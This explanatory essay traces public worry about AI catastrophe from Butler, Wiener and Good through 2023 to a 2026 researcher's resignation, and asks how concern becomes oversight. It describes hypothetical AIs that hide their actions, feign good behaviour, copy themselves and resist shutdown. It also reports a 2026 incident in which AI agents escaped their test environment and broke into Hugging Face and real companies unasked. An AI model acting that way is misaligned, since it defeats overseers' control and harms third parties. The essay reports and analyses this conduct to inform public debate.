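# Public concern about AI catastrophe: how it became mainstream, and whether it can produce collective oversight

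## What is meant by AI catastrophe, and who worried about it before 2023?

An AI catastrophe is harm from artificial intelligence on the scale of mass death, permanent loss of human control or human extinction. For most of the computer age, only a handful of mathematicians, philosophers and programmers warned of one, and most AI researchers ignored them or thought they were wrong. By autumn 2026, most Americans polled said they shared the worry. Public concern can grow for years without producing collective oversight, which means that people outside an AI company can see what it builds, influence it and stop it, through governments, courts, elections or citizens' bodies.

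Extinction risk, the chance that AI causes the death of all humans, is a narrower idea than AI catastrophe. A pandemic engineered with AI's help that killed a tenth of the world's population would be a catastrophe but not an extinction. So would a future in which people survived but had permanently lost any say in how the world ran.

Insiders often express the danger as p(doom), their own estimate of the probability that AI leads to catastrophe. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* reports estimates of 99.99% from the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, around 20% from Elon Musk, and 10% to 25% from Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic. The AI scientist Yann LeCun said only that doom was much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. These figures are hard to compare because some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or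 the loss of human control. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, gives a range of 10% to 20% himself, but he told CNN that anybody who gives such a number is making a wild guess.

A frontier system is an AI model at or near the most capable level that exists at the time, so models lose the label as better ones appear. Superintelligence is AI that exceeds human ability across nearly all mental tasks. The definition concerns only ability, so a superintelligence need not be conscious or malicious. Much of the early argument was mistaken on this point.

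People who fear an AI catastrophe usually have one of two routes in mind. In the first, a terrorist group or a government uses a very capable system to make a biological or chemical weapon, or to cripple a country's infrastructure. In the second, the AI itself acts outside human control. Its goals differ from what its makers intended, and it is capable enough to hide what it is doing, copy itself elsewhere and resist a shutdown. The second route looks more dangerous if AI systems help to build their successors, since each generation might arrive before people had understood the last. The 2026 International AI Safety Report judged, by Axios' account, that existing systems could not yet cause humanity to lose control, though Axios also noted recent cases of AI agents acting autonomously and maliciously. Restricting who may use a system helps against misuse but does nothing about a system that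 its own developer cannot control.

### Four senses of "mainstream"

A worry can be mainstream because the media cover it widely, because most people believe it, because voters rank it highly, or because officials can voice it without risk to themselves. Writers often treat evidence for one of these as if it proved another. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning about superintelligence, his post drew more than 100 million views within days (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*). The view count is excellent evidence of attention but poor evidence of what the viewers concluded, and, as Lichtenberg pointed out, it has no bearing on whether Coxon was right.

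Salience is how important an issue is to people compared with other issues, which is distinct from what they believe about it. Someone can sincerely tell a pollster that AI might end humanity and still vote based on grocery prices.

Political commentators' standard model for the fourth sense, what officials can safely say, is the Overton window. Joseph Overton worked at the Mackinac Center for Public Policy, a free-market think tank in Michigan. In the mid-1990s he needed to explain to potential donors how an organisation that doesn't run in elections or vote on bills could still affect policy, according to the Mackinac Center's *What Is the Overton Window* (2025). He arranged the policy options on an issue along a line, from the least government interference to the most. Politicians can safely support only the options within one stretch of that line, the window, and they risk losing votes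 if they champion anything outside it. A politician sometimes shifts the window by bravely endorsing a policy, but this is rare. Much more often, according to the Mackinac Center's *A Brief Explanation of The Overton Window*, slow changes in a society's norms move the window and politicians follow. The beliefs that move it can be false as well as true.

Lichtenberg applied the model to the claim that advanced AI could cause human extinction, and judged that until 2026 politicians mostly could not make this claim without risking their careers. That seems fair, but it stretches the model, because Overton's line consisted of policies rather than claims. A senator who calls extinction risk frightening has not yet endorsed a policy, and he may find that the remark does his career no harm while a vote to halt an AI company's work would do it a great deal.

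### From concern to oversight

Six things have to happen before a worried public gets collective oversight. People have to hear the warning (attention) and accept it (belief). They have to care about it more than most of their other concerns (priority). Then they have to use votes, donations, petitions or lawsuits to ask for something that someone in power can grant (political demand). A legislature, regulator or court has to grant it (decision). Finally, someone has to make unwilling companies comply (enforcement).

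Candace Lightner formed Mothers Against Drunk Driving in the United States in 1980, after her daughter died. She asked for two specific changes, a higher drinking age and lower blood alcohol limits. According to the Mackinac Center, the campaign took decades to make tough penalties the law in all fifty states.

The order can vary. A judge can rule against a company before most people care, and officials sometimes take up a danger that few voters have heard of. A company may also slow down voluntarily in response to public alarm. That could make people safer, but it isn't collective oversight if the company can reverse the choice at any time.

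### The early warnings

People worried about machines taking over before computers existed. In 1863 the writer Samuel Butler argued in a letter to a New Zealand newspaper that machines would succeed humans as the supreme power on earth, and he wanted every one of them destroyed, as Pessimists Archive's *A Warning About AI from 1863 (!)* recounts. Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped to found computer science, cited Butler in 1951. Turing argued that thinking machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by conversing with each other, so at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". He also expected opposition to such machines from intellectuals afraid for their jobs.

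Turing gave little explanation of how his prediction would come true. Wiener (1960) supplied a mechanism in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had written the founding book of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. His evidence was a checkers program that learned from its past games. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, it could beat its programmer, who no longer fully understood the purpose of its tactics.

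Wiener also argued that people may be able to work out what any machine is doing, given enough time, but the machine may finish first, much as a driver may see a wall too late to brake. An off switch doesn't solve this, because somebody has to realize in time that they should use it. Wiener compared the situation to ataxia, an illness in which a patient can have healthy muscles but fall over because his body sends him no information about its position.

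The last part of Wiener's argument was that machines follow instructions literally. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output could bankrupt its owner with unsold bottles. A machine trained on war games with badly chosen rules might sacrifice the nation's survival to win on points. Neither failure requires a machine smarter than a person. Wiener concluded that if people can't interfere once a machine has started, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one they want.

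*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) extended the discussion to superintelligence. I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked under Turing on wartime codebreaking, imagined a machine that far surpassed any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. The resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. The danger was that it might not be. Good still favored building the machine, and wrote in the first sentence of his abstract that human survival depended on building it early.

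Few people in the field took up the warning. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom later wrote that the pioneers of AI mostly "did not countenance the possibility that their enterprise might involve risk". They had expected rapid progress after the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which many regard as the birth of the field, but funding collapsed in the 1970s and again at the end of the 1980s. Forecasters kept predicting that human-level AI was about twenty years away.

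By 2010 a small non-profit, the Singularity Institute, was working on the concern. It was later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky became the best-known advocate of the idea. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) feared that a superintelligent AI would be indifferent to humans, and dismissed the idea of a robot rebellion as science fiction. An AI of this kind, with almost any goal, might find another use for the energy and materials humans need to live. It might also behave well until it was strong enough to stop pretending, so good behaviour in early tests would prove little.

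The institute researched "Friendly AI", a system whose benevolent goals would survive its own self-improvement, rather than seeking public control of the technology. Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, had suggested global restrictions in 2000. Yudkowsky and colleagues replied that AI's benefits could be enormous, and that competition between countries for them would make a restrictive treaty hard to enforce. By contrast, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard recalled in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI* that he had argued in a 2002 book that the public should learn about AI and exercise democratic control over its development.

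### Famous names, 2014 and 2015

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) brought concern about AI catastrophe to a wider audience. Brundage (2015), reviewing the book in *Futures*, found it clearer and more rigorous than earlier work. In August 2014, Elon Musk recommended it on Twitter and added that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. That October, answering a question at MIT, he said AI was probably humanity's "biggest existential threat" and that he was increasingly inclined to favour regulatory oversight, perhaps national and international, according to Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014). He had also joined a $40 million investment in Vicarious, a company trying to build an artificial brain, and said he wanted to keep an eye on the field.

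The physicist Stephen Hawking followed in December, warning in the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". He said it would redesign itself at an increasing rate, while humans were limited by slow biological evolution. In the same article, Rollo Carpenter, creator of the chatbot Cleverbot, took a milder view. He expected people to stay in charge for "a decently long time" but said nobody could quite know what would happen after that.

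On 11 January 2015, a week after a conference in Puerto Rico, AI scientists and safety researchers published an open letter. It began with over 70 signatories, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) from CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risks. More than 11,000 people eventually signed. *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (Galef, 2015) lists coverage by 13 outlets, including the BBC and CNBC. Within days, Musk had pledged $10 million for the kind of research the signatories wanted, according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots.

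The Future of Life Institute's 2015 open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, is weak evidence that AI scientists feared a catastrophe. Its signatories called for research to make AI "robust and beneficial" and to avoid "potential pitfalls", but they did not mention extinction or ask for regulation. People who disagreed about the danger, such as LeCun and Yudkowsky, could therefore both sign it.

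### Why critics dismissed the idea

Andrew Ng, who had built AI at Google before moving to the Chinese search company Baidu, is remembered for dismissing fears of evil AI. In Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, an interview from February 2015, he said he did not work on preventing evil AI for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. It might be a terrible problem in some distant century, but nobody could do anything productive about it yet. He also pointed out that translation programs had already processed far more Chinese and English text than any person could read in a lifetime, yet still translated worse than people did. He inferred that human-level AI would need substantially different algorithms. He thought people should worry about job losses instead.

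Others made related objections in 2016, when the White House asked for comments on AI. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) contains a selection. The US Chamber of Commerce replied that fears of rogue AI rested on the mistaken idea that machines can become sentient. Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, a think tank, saw no quantifiable risk and said doomsday scenarios belonged in science fiction novels and high-school debate clubs. Stephen Smith, writing for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a society of AI researchers, said that most researchers were sceptical of superintelligence and that false perceptions of threat should not curtail their work. A special interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery complained that the media featured "celebrity non-experts".

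The complaint about sentience did not apply to Wiener or the Singularity Institute. Both described machines competently pursuing the wrong goal, and neither assumed that a machine would have to become sentient or evil to do so. In the AAAI submission, Smith came close to Wiener's concern by urging the government to consider limiting the speed and scale of automated decisions in some settings so that people could keep control.

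Ng's argument that the danger was distant was much better. AI had a long record of broken promises, and in 2015 nobody could show a path from existing software to a superintelligence. But the Mars comparison assumes that people would see the danger coming decades ahead, and experts were not good at judging how far off it was. Bostrom had guessed that programs might beat the world champion at the board game Go in about a decade. Higginbotham (2016) reported in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* that Ng repeated his Mars line at a conference on 9 March 2016, the morning after Google's software had beaten a top human player. Six years earlier, the Singularity Institute's researchers had more cautiously concluded that not knowing when human-level AI would arrive was no reason to be confident that it would arrive late.

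American officials sided with the critics. In *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the White House's National Science and Technology Council agreed with what it called a private-sector consensus that human-level general AI was at least decades away. It concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy", because the government should do almost exactly the same things in the near to medium term whether or not the fears were justified. It should deal with present problems of security, privacy and safety, and fund some longer-term research. This reasoning holds only if the larger danger needs no early measures of its own, such as a limit on how capable a system anyone may build. President Barack Obama thought it somewhat prudent to watch for signs of general intelligence, but expected that a later generation would be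 able to "see it coming and figure it out".

So White House officials had considered the subject and put it aside. In the following years, the claim that AI could cause extinction circulated among AI researchers and on the forums of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. According to Lichtenberg, the claim was still largely absent from the US Senate floor at the end of 2022, when OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT to the public.

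## How did the subject enter the news between 2023 and August 2026?

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and over a million people were using it within days. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, news sites' coverage did not pick up until January and February 2023, around the time Microsoft added a similar chatbot to its search engine, Bing. That February, New York Times columnist Kevin Roose published a conversation in which the Bing chatbot produced declarations of love for him. According to Techdirt's *2023*, a hostile account of "the year of AI panic", Microsoft's chief technology officer later called it one of the most-read stories in the newspaper's history.

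By the spring of 2023, people could try a capable machine at home, whereas they had to imagine one when they heard the warnings of 2014 and 2015.

### Three warnings in ten weeks

In *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter dated 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The letter described an "out-of-control race" to build digital minds that not even their creators could reliably control, and argued that society had paused other potentially catastrophic technologies before. The Decoder listed Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Turing Prize winner Yoshua Bengio and three researchers from DeepMind, Google's AI company, among the signatories. More than 30,000 people eventually signed.

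No leading lab stopped, and within weeks Musk was talking about launching a rival to ChatGPT. Eliezer Yudkowsky thought the letter asked for far too little, and wrote in TIME that if anyone built a superhuman AI under current conditions, everyone on Earth would probably die. On 30 March, a Fox News reporter asked the White House press secretary about this, and people in the briefing room laughed.

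At the start of May 2023, Geoffrey Hinton left Google so that he could speak freely about the risks of AI. According to Lichtenberg, he told the New York Times that he had once thought general AI was decades away but now expected it sooner. *The narratives shaping Artificial Intelligence discourse in 2023* (Corzo, 2023) reports that the newspaper's article had drawn 88,000 engagements by 1 June, more than any other article about AI so far that year. Corzo works for NewsWhip, which tracks how people respond to news on social media. NewsWhip also recorded a lot of interest in AI that had nothing to do with catastrophe. A tweet by Musk about how Twitter was using AI drew 191,000 engagements, and an article about the rapper Ice Cube calling AI music "demonic" drew nearly 30,000.

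On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a 22-word statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic (Nerlich, 2023, *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*), as well as Hinton, Bengio, a California congressman and a former president of Estonia (Heaven, *How existential risk became the biggest meme in AI*). Unlike the 2015 letter, the statement named extinction, and the people building the most capable systems signed it. But it included no specific requests, so a government could agree with it without taking any action.

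News outlets covered the story heavily. TIME's 12 June cover read "THE END OF HUMANITY". Many newspapers reported that an adviser to British prime minister Rishi Sunak had said AI could be powerful enough to kill many humans within two years. Nerlich describes a cartoon from the period in which a man in a pub takes comfort that the two-year deadline means he can stop worrying about climate change.

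Some commentators thought the press had overreacted. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compared the warnings to the population bomb, peak oil and other predicted catastrophes that never arrived, and treated it as settled that the AI warnings were wrong. We can learn little about AI from a bad forecast about oil, though a long run of bad forecasts is a good reason to ask for evidence. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* complained more narrowly that journalists rarely explained how much two communities, effective altruists and the online rationalist movement, had shaped the debate. That was a fair criticism of the reporting, but it applies less well to Hinton and Bengio, who had spent their careers in mainstream AI research.

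### Bletchley

Governments took the subject much more seriously than they had in 2016. On 30 October 2023 President Joe Biden signed an executive order that increased safety requirements for AI models and reporting duties for their developers. Two days later Sunak opened an international summit at Bletchley Park. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, acknowledged in a joint declaration that the most capable models had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Britain also set up a public institute to test such models.

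Kamala Harris, the American vice president, drew attention to harms other than extinction. She argued in London that a person who loses healthcare because of a faulty algorithm also faces a threat that feels existential.

The Bletchley summit was the high point of official interest in AI catastrophe up to then, but the public barely noticed. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) found that the summit had little effect on Google searches for "AI extinction".

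### The quiet period

Felix Simon, who studies journalism and AI, told the Columbia Journalism Review that press coverage of a new technology usually follows a cycle. Writers first predict utopia or catastrophe. After a few months they turn to the technology's real-world effects, and then coverage declines. The magazine doubted that coverage of chatbots would decline soon, and it was right, but coverage of the risk of extinction did decline.

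By then people had found uses for the technology, and they had few other grievances against it that a warning could build on. In May 2024 OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its safety researcher Jan Leike resigned amid disputes over safety. Lichtenberg thinks many readers saw the coverage as part of a boardroom drama, because OpenAI's directors had fired and then reinstated its chief executive, Sam Altman, six months earlier.

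Official interest faded soon afterwards. Donald Trump revoked Biden's order after returning to office in January 2025, and AIhub's *Top AI ethics and policy issues of 2025 and what to expect* (2026) describes the change as a real shift in attitude, towards deregulation and fast innovation. In February, governments met in Paris for the successor to the Bletchley summit, which France had renamed the AI Action Summit. President Emmanuel Macron promoted €109 billion of investment in French AI there, and US Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. Britain and the United States declined to sign the closing declaration. Within days, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

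In the fifteen months between the two summits, AI systems became more capable, and nobody showed that the danger had decreased. But the politicians in office changed, and so did what they hoped to gain from AI.

### A scenario, a book and a proposed ban

Campaigners tried new formats in 2025. In April the AI Futures Project, a small group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*, an almost month-by-month story about a fictional company whose AI takes over AI research and produces a superintelligence by the end of 2027. In one ending, the company keeps racing against a Chinese rival and the AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other, the company slows down and people keep control. US Vice President JD Vance said in an interview that May that he had read it, but Trippenbach and colleagues judged that the scenario got only short-term media attention. In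 July 2026 the AI Futures Project published another scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the Center for AI Safety covered in its newsletter (*AISN #77*).

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. They argued that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill all humans, whichever company or country built it, and that governments therefore had to agree to stop its development. The book became a bestseller.

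In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published another statement, whose signatories called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that companies could build it safely and the public strongly supported it. The ban would have no fixed end date, unlike the six-month pause the institute had requested in 2023. No government adopted it. The signatories included Hinton and Bengio, as well as people from far outside computer science, such as Prince Harry, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and Trump's former chief strategist Steve Bannon.

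Five months later, on 24 March 2026, Soares gave an interview titled *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy. According to its introduction, people had gone from demanding a pause to using AI for work, school and planning their children's birthday parties. The title is weak evidence of what the public was discussing, but it suggests that Soares's recent bestseller on the subject had little effect.

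### 2026: incidents as well as predictions

Two weeks after that interview, in April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that it said was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company kept it from general release and gave selected organisations access so they could repair their systems first. Mythos made misuse of a very capable system, one of the two commonly described routes to catastrophe, much easier to picture. It also gave officials a practical problem to solve, and White House policy on such models changed afterwards.

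An example of the second route came in July, when OpenAI agents escaped from the closed environment in which the company was testing them and broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. This was an actual case of AI acting outside human control, which critics had long said was a fear from science fiction. Nobody died, and the episode does not prove that a future system could escape for good. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that the incident had rattled Washington by September.

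That same month, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for pacing AI development, which means deliberately limiting how fast companies develop or release frontier systems. Lichtenberg reports that the signatories included Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist. Their request was milder than the March 2023 demand for a halt, since having the means to slow down doesn't commit anyone to using them. They were in a much better position than the 2023 signatories to know what the companies were building. But the letter did not cause the kind of bipartisan alarm in Congress that followed a single resignation in September.

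### Did attention rise steadily?

Researchers have measured two different things, coverage of AI's risks in general and interest in extinction, and the results differ.

General news coverage of AI jumped in 2023. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) compared the six months before ChatGPT's launch with the six months after, using 5,846 articles that mentioned AI from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites. The monthly average rose from 132 articles to 842, a little over sixfold, although the paper's abstract gives a tenfold rise. Some of the increase may come from the method, because the study collected its articles through Google, which may favour recent pages.

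They also used software to label each sentence about AI by the kind of situation it described, such as a warning or a risk. The share of articles with at least one danger-related label rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. Two people then read 400 of the danger-related sentences. AI was the source of the danger in about a third of those published before the launch and about two thirds of those published after it. Much of the change came from practical worries such as fraud, but vague or very broad threats also roughly doubled, to nearly 30% of the sentences. The sample ends on 31 May 2023, one day after the extinction statement, so the press had become more fearful before most coverage of the statement appeared.

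The longest series comes from *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (Shen, 2026), which searched 387,051 Wall Street Journal articles for those containing both a term for AI and a word such as "risk", "fear" or "crisis". These articles made up 0.31% of the newspaper's output in 2016 and 7.70% in 2025, rising especially sharply after 2022. They did not become less common when stories about extinction did.

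However, an article could meet Shen's test without being about the dangers of AI, let alone catastrophe. Shen sorted the articles into 18 recurring topics and discarded four because hardly any of their leading articles discussed harm from AI. Software then matched the remaining topics to seven standard categories of AI risk. The category for failures of AI safety, which includes loss of control, received no weight. The Journal did run articles about extinction, but they were too small a share of the total to show up in the results.

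Studies that separate the risks also find that catastrophe was a minor theme. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, examined 16,312 English-language articles from 27 countries that reported harmful effects of AI between January 2022 and October 2024. Their results were:

| Type of risk | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Societal, such as job losses and political deception | 50.6% |
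| Legal and rights-related, such as privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as over-reliance on AI | 14.2% |
| Content safety, such as abusive material | 8.3% |
| Existential | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

An article could count towards several rows. An AI model sorted the articles, and the researchers found that it had put about 15% of a checked sample in a plainly wrong category, so the 7.2% is approximate. They also had to leave out paywalled articles. Right-wing outlets mentioned existential risk somewhat more often than left-wing ones, at 9.1% against 6.8%. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) found that in Sweden, articles about short-term risks multiplied from January 2023, while those about long-term risks increased only modestly. Most of the articles in that study made no central argument about risk.

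All this makes "the year of AI panic" look like an exaggeration. Frightening headlines surged in May and June 2023, but much more of the reporting was about products, jobs and cheating at school. The subject was not new to the press either. On 8 June 2023, Nerlich searched a news database for English-language articles that mentioned both AI and "existential risk" and found over 2,000 published since 2005, with the numbers starting to climb around 2017.

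Searches for "AI extinction" rose and fell much more abruptly. Trippenbach and colleagues tracked searches from August 2021 to September 2025 using Google Trends, which shows how popular a search term is relative to its own peak or to other terms. Interest in "AI extinction" started very low and peaked in late May 2023, when the extinction statement came out. A smaller rise in August 2025 accompanied a much larger surge in searches for "AI suicide", which followed news coverage of the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had confided in ChatGPT. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until that month, when they also rose.

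This finding suits Trippenbach and colleagues, who want campaigners to talk about jobs and children instead of extinction, but they acknowledge that search data are volatile. *Why did interest in AI risk and AI safety spike in June*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that searches for "AI risk" and "AI safety" jumped on 5 June 2025, stayed high for eight weeks and dropped back on 2 August. The author could not explain the pattern, and such sudden changes look more like a quirk in the data than a change in what people cared about. The 2023 peak is more believable because it coincides with a famous event.

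Shen's series ends in December 2025 and the Google Trends series three months earlier, so neither captures the effect of Mythos or the break-in at Hugging Face. The evidence for 2026 is mainly journalists' judgement. Fortune (2026) reported that anxiety about AI had reached record levels after the break-in. But according to Axios, the backlash was still mostly about lost jobs, deepfakes, power bills and data centers. *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, 2026) describes p(doom) as "an esoteric debate" until September.

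## Why did one resignation in September 2026 reach so many people?

Jacob Coxon was 27 and almost unknown to the public when he left Anthropic. He had spent three years researching pretraining, the stage in which an AI model first learns from an enormous amount of data. He did most of that work at OpenAI and spent the last four months at Anthropic. On the evening of 8 September 2026, he announced his resignation in seven posts on X. He wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly" and accused both of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build a superintelligence that could improve itself.

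He criticised the two companies for different reasons, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. He thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff had, but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as careful. In his second post he wrote that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He added that many executives and senior researchers chose sensible-sounding words for the press, but that he had heard the same people express fear in private.

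Coxon was describing his colleagues' beliefs rather than exposing misconduct. He said in an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety, but he expected that companies under pressure to race would eventually cut corners. He left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he could not profit from them, though he still had a stake in OpenAI. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the AI industry, thought Coxon was well placed to say what people at the two companies believed. But Marcus (2026) argued in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* that some of Coxon's other claims were speculative or outside his expertise, and that journalists too rarely separated those claims from his account of what his colleagues believed.

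Coxon's former colleagues backed him the same night. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the problem of making an AI system's goals match what its makers intend, replied that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He estimated the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that more senior employees were generally more concerned (Axios, 2026, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*). Joe Benton, another safety researcher at the company, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". By 13 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed (paddo, 2026, *I Agree With Jacob*).

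Hubinger's figure was a personal judgment, and not an unusual one. Nolan compares it with a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, in which the typical machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance of human extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when the question specified losing control of advanced AI. Hubinger was unusual in telling the public that his company had no plan for solving the problem while he was still employed to solve it.

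### Washington and London

American politicians responded within a day. Axios reported that Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, accused AI companies of a "blind race to build a death machine first". Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, renewed his push for an AI kill switch. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who had already proposed banning superintelligence, arranged a briefing for senators the following week. Surprisingly, Ted Cruz, a Republican senator and one of Washington's loudest advocates of beating China in AI, called the risks "dangerous and frightening" and said guardrails were needed.

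People described this reaction as bipartisan, which was true but generous. Cruz was the only Republican among the five members of Congress whom Axios named, and Sanders and Lieu were pressing proposals they already had. By 11 September, though, growing numbers of lawmakers were calling for new rules, according to Reuters' *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn* (2026). The Pentagon rejected the warning (Constantin, 2026, *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*). The writer Claire Berlinski saw only "a minor social media brouhaha" and predicted that it would have no effect in Congress, in a comment that Josh of Arc (2026) quotes in *What the Hell Happened This Week?*

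In Britain, more than 70 members of both houses of Parliament signed a letter asking Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support Labour MP Alex Sobel's proposed ban on superintelligence. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach, as Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. The press was covering the letter by 12 September, four days after Coxon resigned. Collecting that many signatures usually takes time, so some of the organising may have begun before his posts. A clearer effect of his resignation was an invitation to give evidence to Parliament, which Koopman (2026) describes in *Former Anthropic researcher behind 'AI could kill us' warning*.

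### Measuring the reach

Other researchers had left the same companies with similar warnings. When Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 and warned that "the world is in peril". Lichtenberg reports that Sharma's post received roughly 1 million views and about 5,000 reposts in its first 48 hours. The Deep Dive's *Anthropic Safety Head Abandons Tech for Poetry, Warns of Global Crises* reports more than 7 million views for his resignation letter. The views may have been counted at different times.

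| Who resigned | When | Reported views on X |
|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike, OpenAI | May 2024 | 6.1 million |
| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic | February 2026 | About 1 million in 48 hours; more than 7 million by another account |
| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic | September 2026 | 142 million in about 36 hours; 169 million by 13 September |

Coxon's thread got about 28 times as many views as Leike's post and at least 20 times as many as Sharma's. If the lower figure for Sharma's views is right, it got perhaps more than 100 times as many as Sharma's.

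These numbers measure how often X displayed a post. X can count one person several times, and it counts people who scroll past without reading. The number of separate people who saw the thread could be far smaller than the view count, although Lichtenberg writes at one point of "over 100 million accounts". The total also doesn't show which part of the thread people saw. On 10 September, when Fortune put Coxon's resignation post at over 150 million views, the post saying that AI could kill everyone had 24.1 million, according to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). Most of the thread's views were of an accusation of recklessness that only implied extinction. Even so, the extinction post alone had about four times as many views as Leike's.

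The figures are too low in another way, because they leave out everyone who heard the story elsewhere. Coxon was soon on CNN with Anderson Cooper and on Fox with Bret Baier. The Daily Wire noted with disapproval that NBC News, TIME and Variety had covered him, and the celebrity news site TMZ did too. Hindustan Times' *America’s great AI freakout has begun* (2026) described worries boiling over in offices and at dinner tables. This breadth is better evidence of a mainstream event than the view count, because editors at outlets with very different audiences each decided that their readers or viewers would care.

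### An audience with reasons to listen

Lichtenberg's main explanation is that the public had turned against the AI industry over data centers, the large buildings full of computers that run AI. When Hinton left Google in 2023, ChatGPT still astonished people and data centers were not a political issue. Three organisations that track American opinion found that it shifted from an even three-way split to majority opposition in February and March 2026. By September, 64% of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos survey said that building data centers rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% worried about higher electricity rates. Local opponents had blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth roughly $130 billion, in the first quarter of the year. Over the summer, the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, a Republican and a Democrat who had welcomed the industry, moved to pause or restrict construction.

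People who resent their power bills may be more willing to believe the worst of AI companies and share an insider's attack on them, even if they don't fear extinction. The timing fits reasonably well, because Sharma resigned just as opinion was turning and Coxon resigned seven months later, but Lichtenberg offers no other evidence. If resentment of data centers drove the reaction, people in places with a local data center dispute should have shared the thread or searched for Coxon more than similar people elsewhere, but national polls can't show whether they did.

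A second possible explanation is the summer's security incidents. In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, the AI researcher Lambert (2026) argues that warnings about AI risk had little effect for years, until the break-in at Hugging Face and OpenAI's mathematical breakthroughs made people more receptive. Both Coxon and Marks pointed to the incidents, and Marks stressed that models from several developers had broken into real companies "even though no one asked them to". Leike and Sharma had no similar event to cite. On the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI also briefed reporters on a new result about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, and told them it had started training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one.

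Lambert also thinks fear sells, which is surely true, but it was just as true in 2024.

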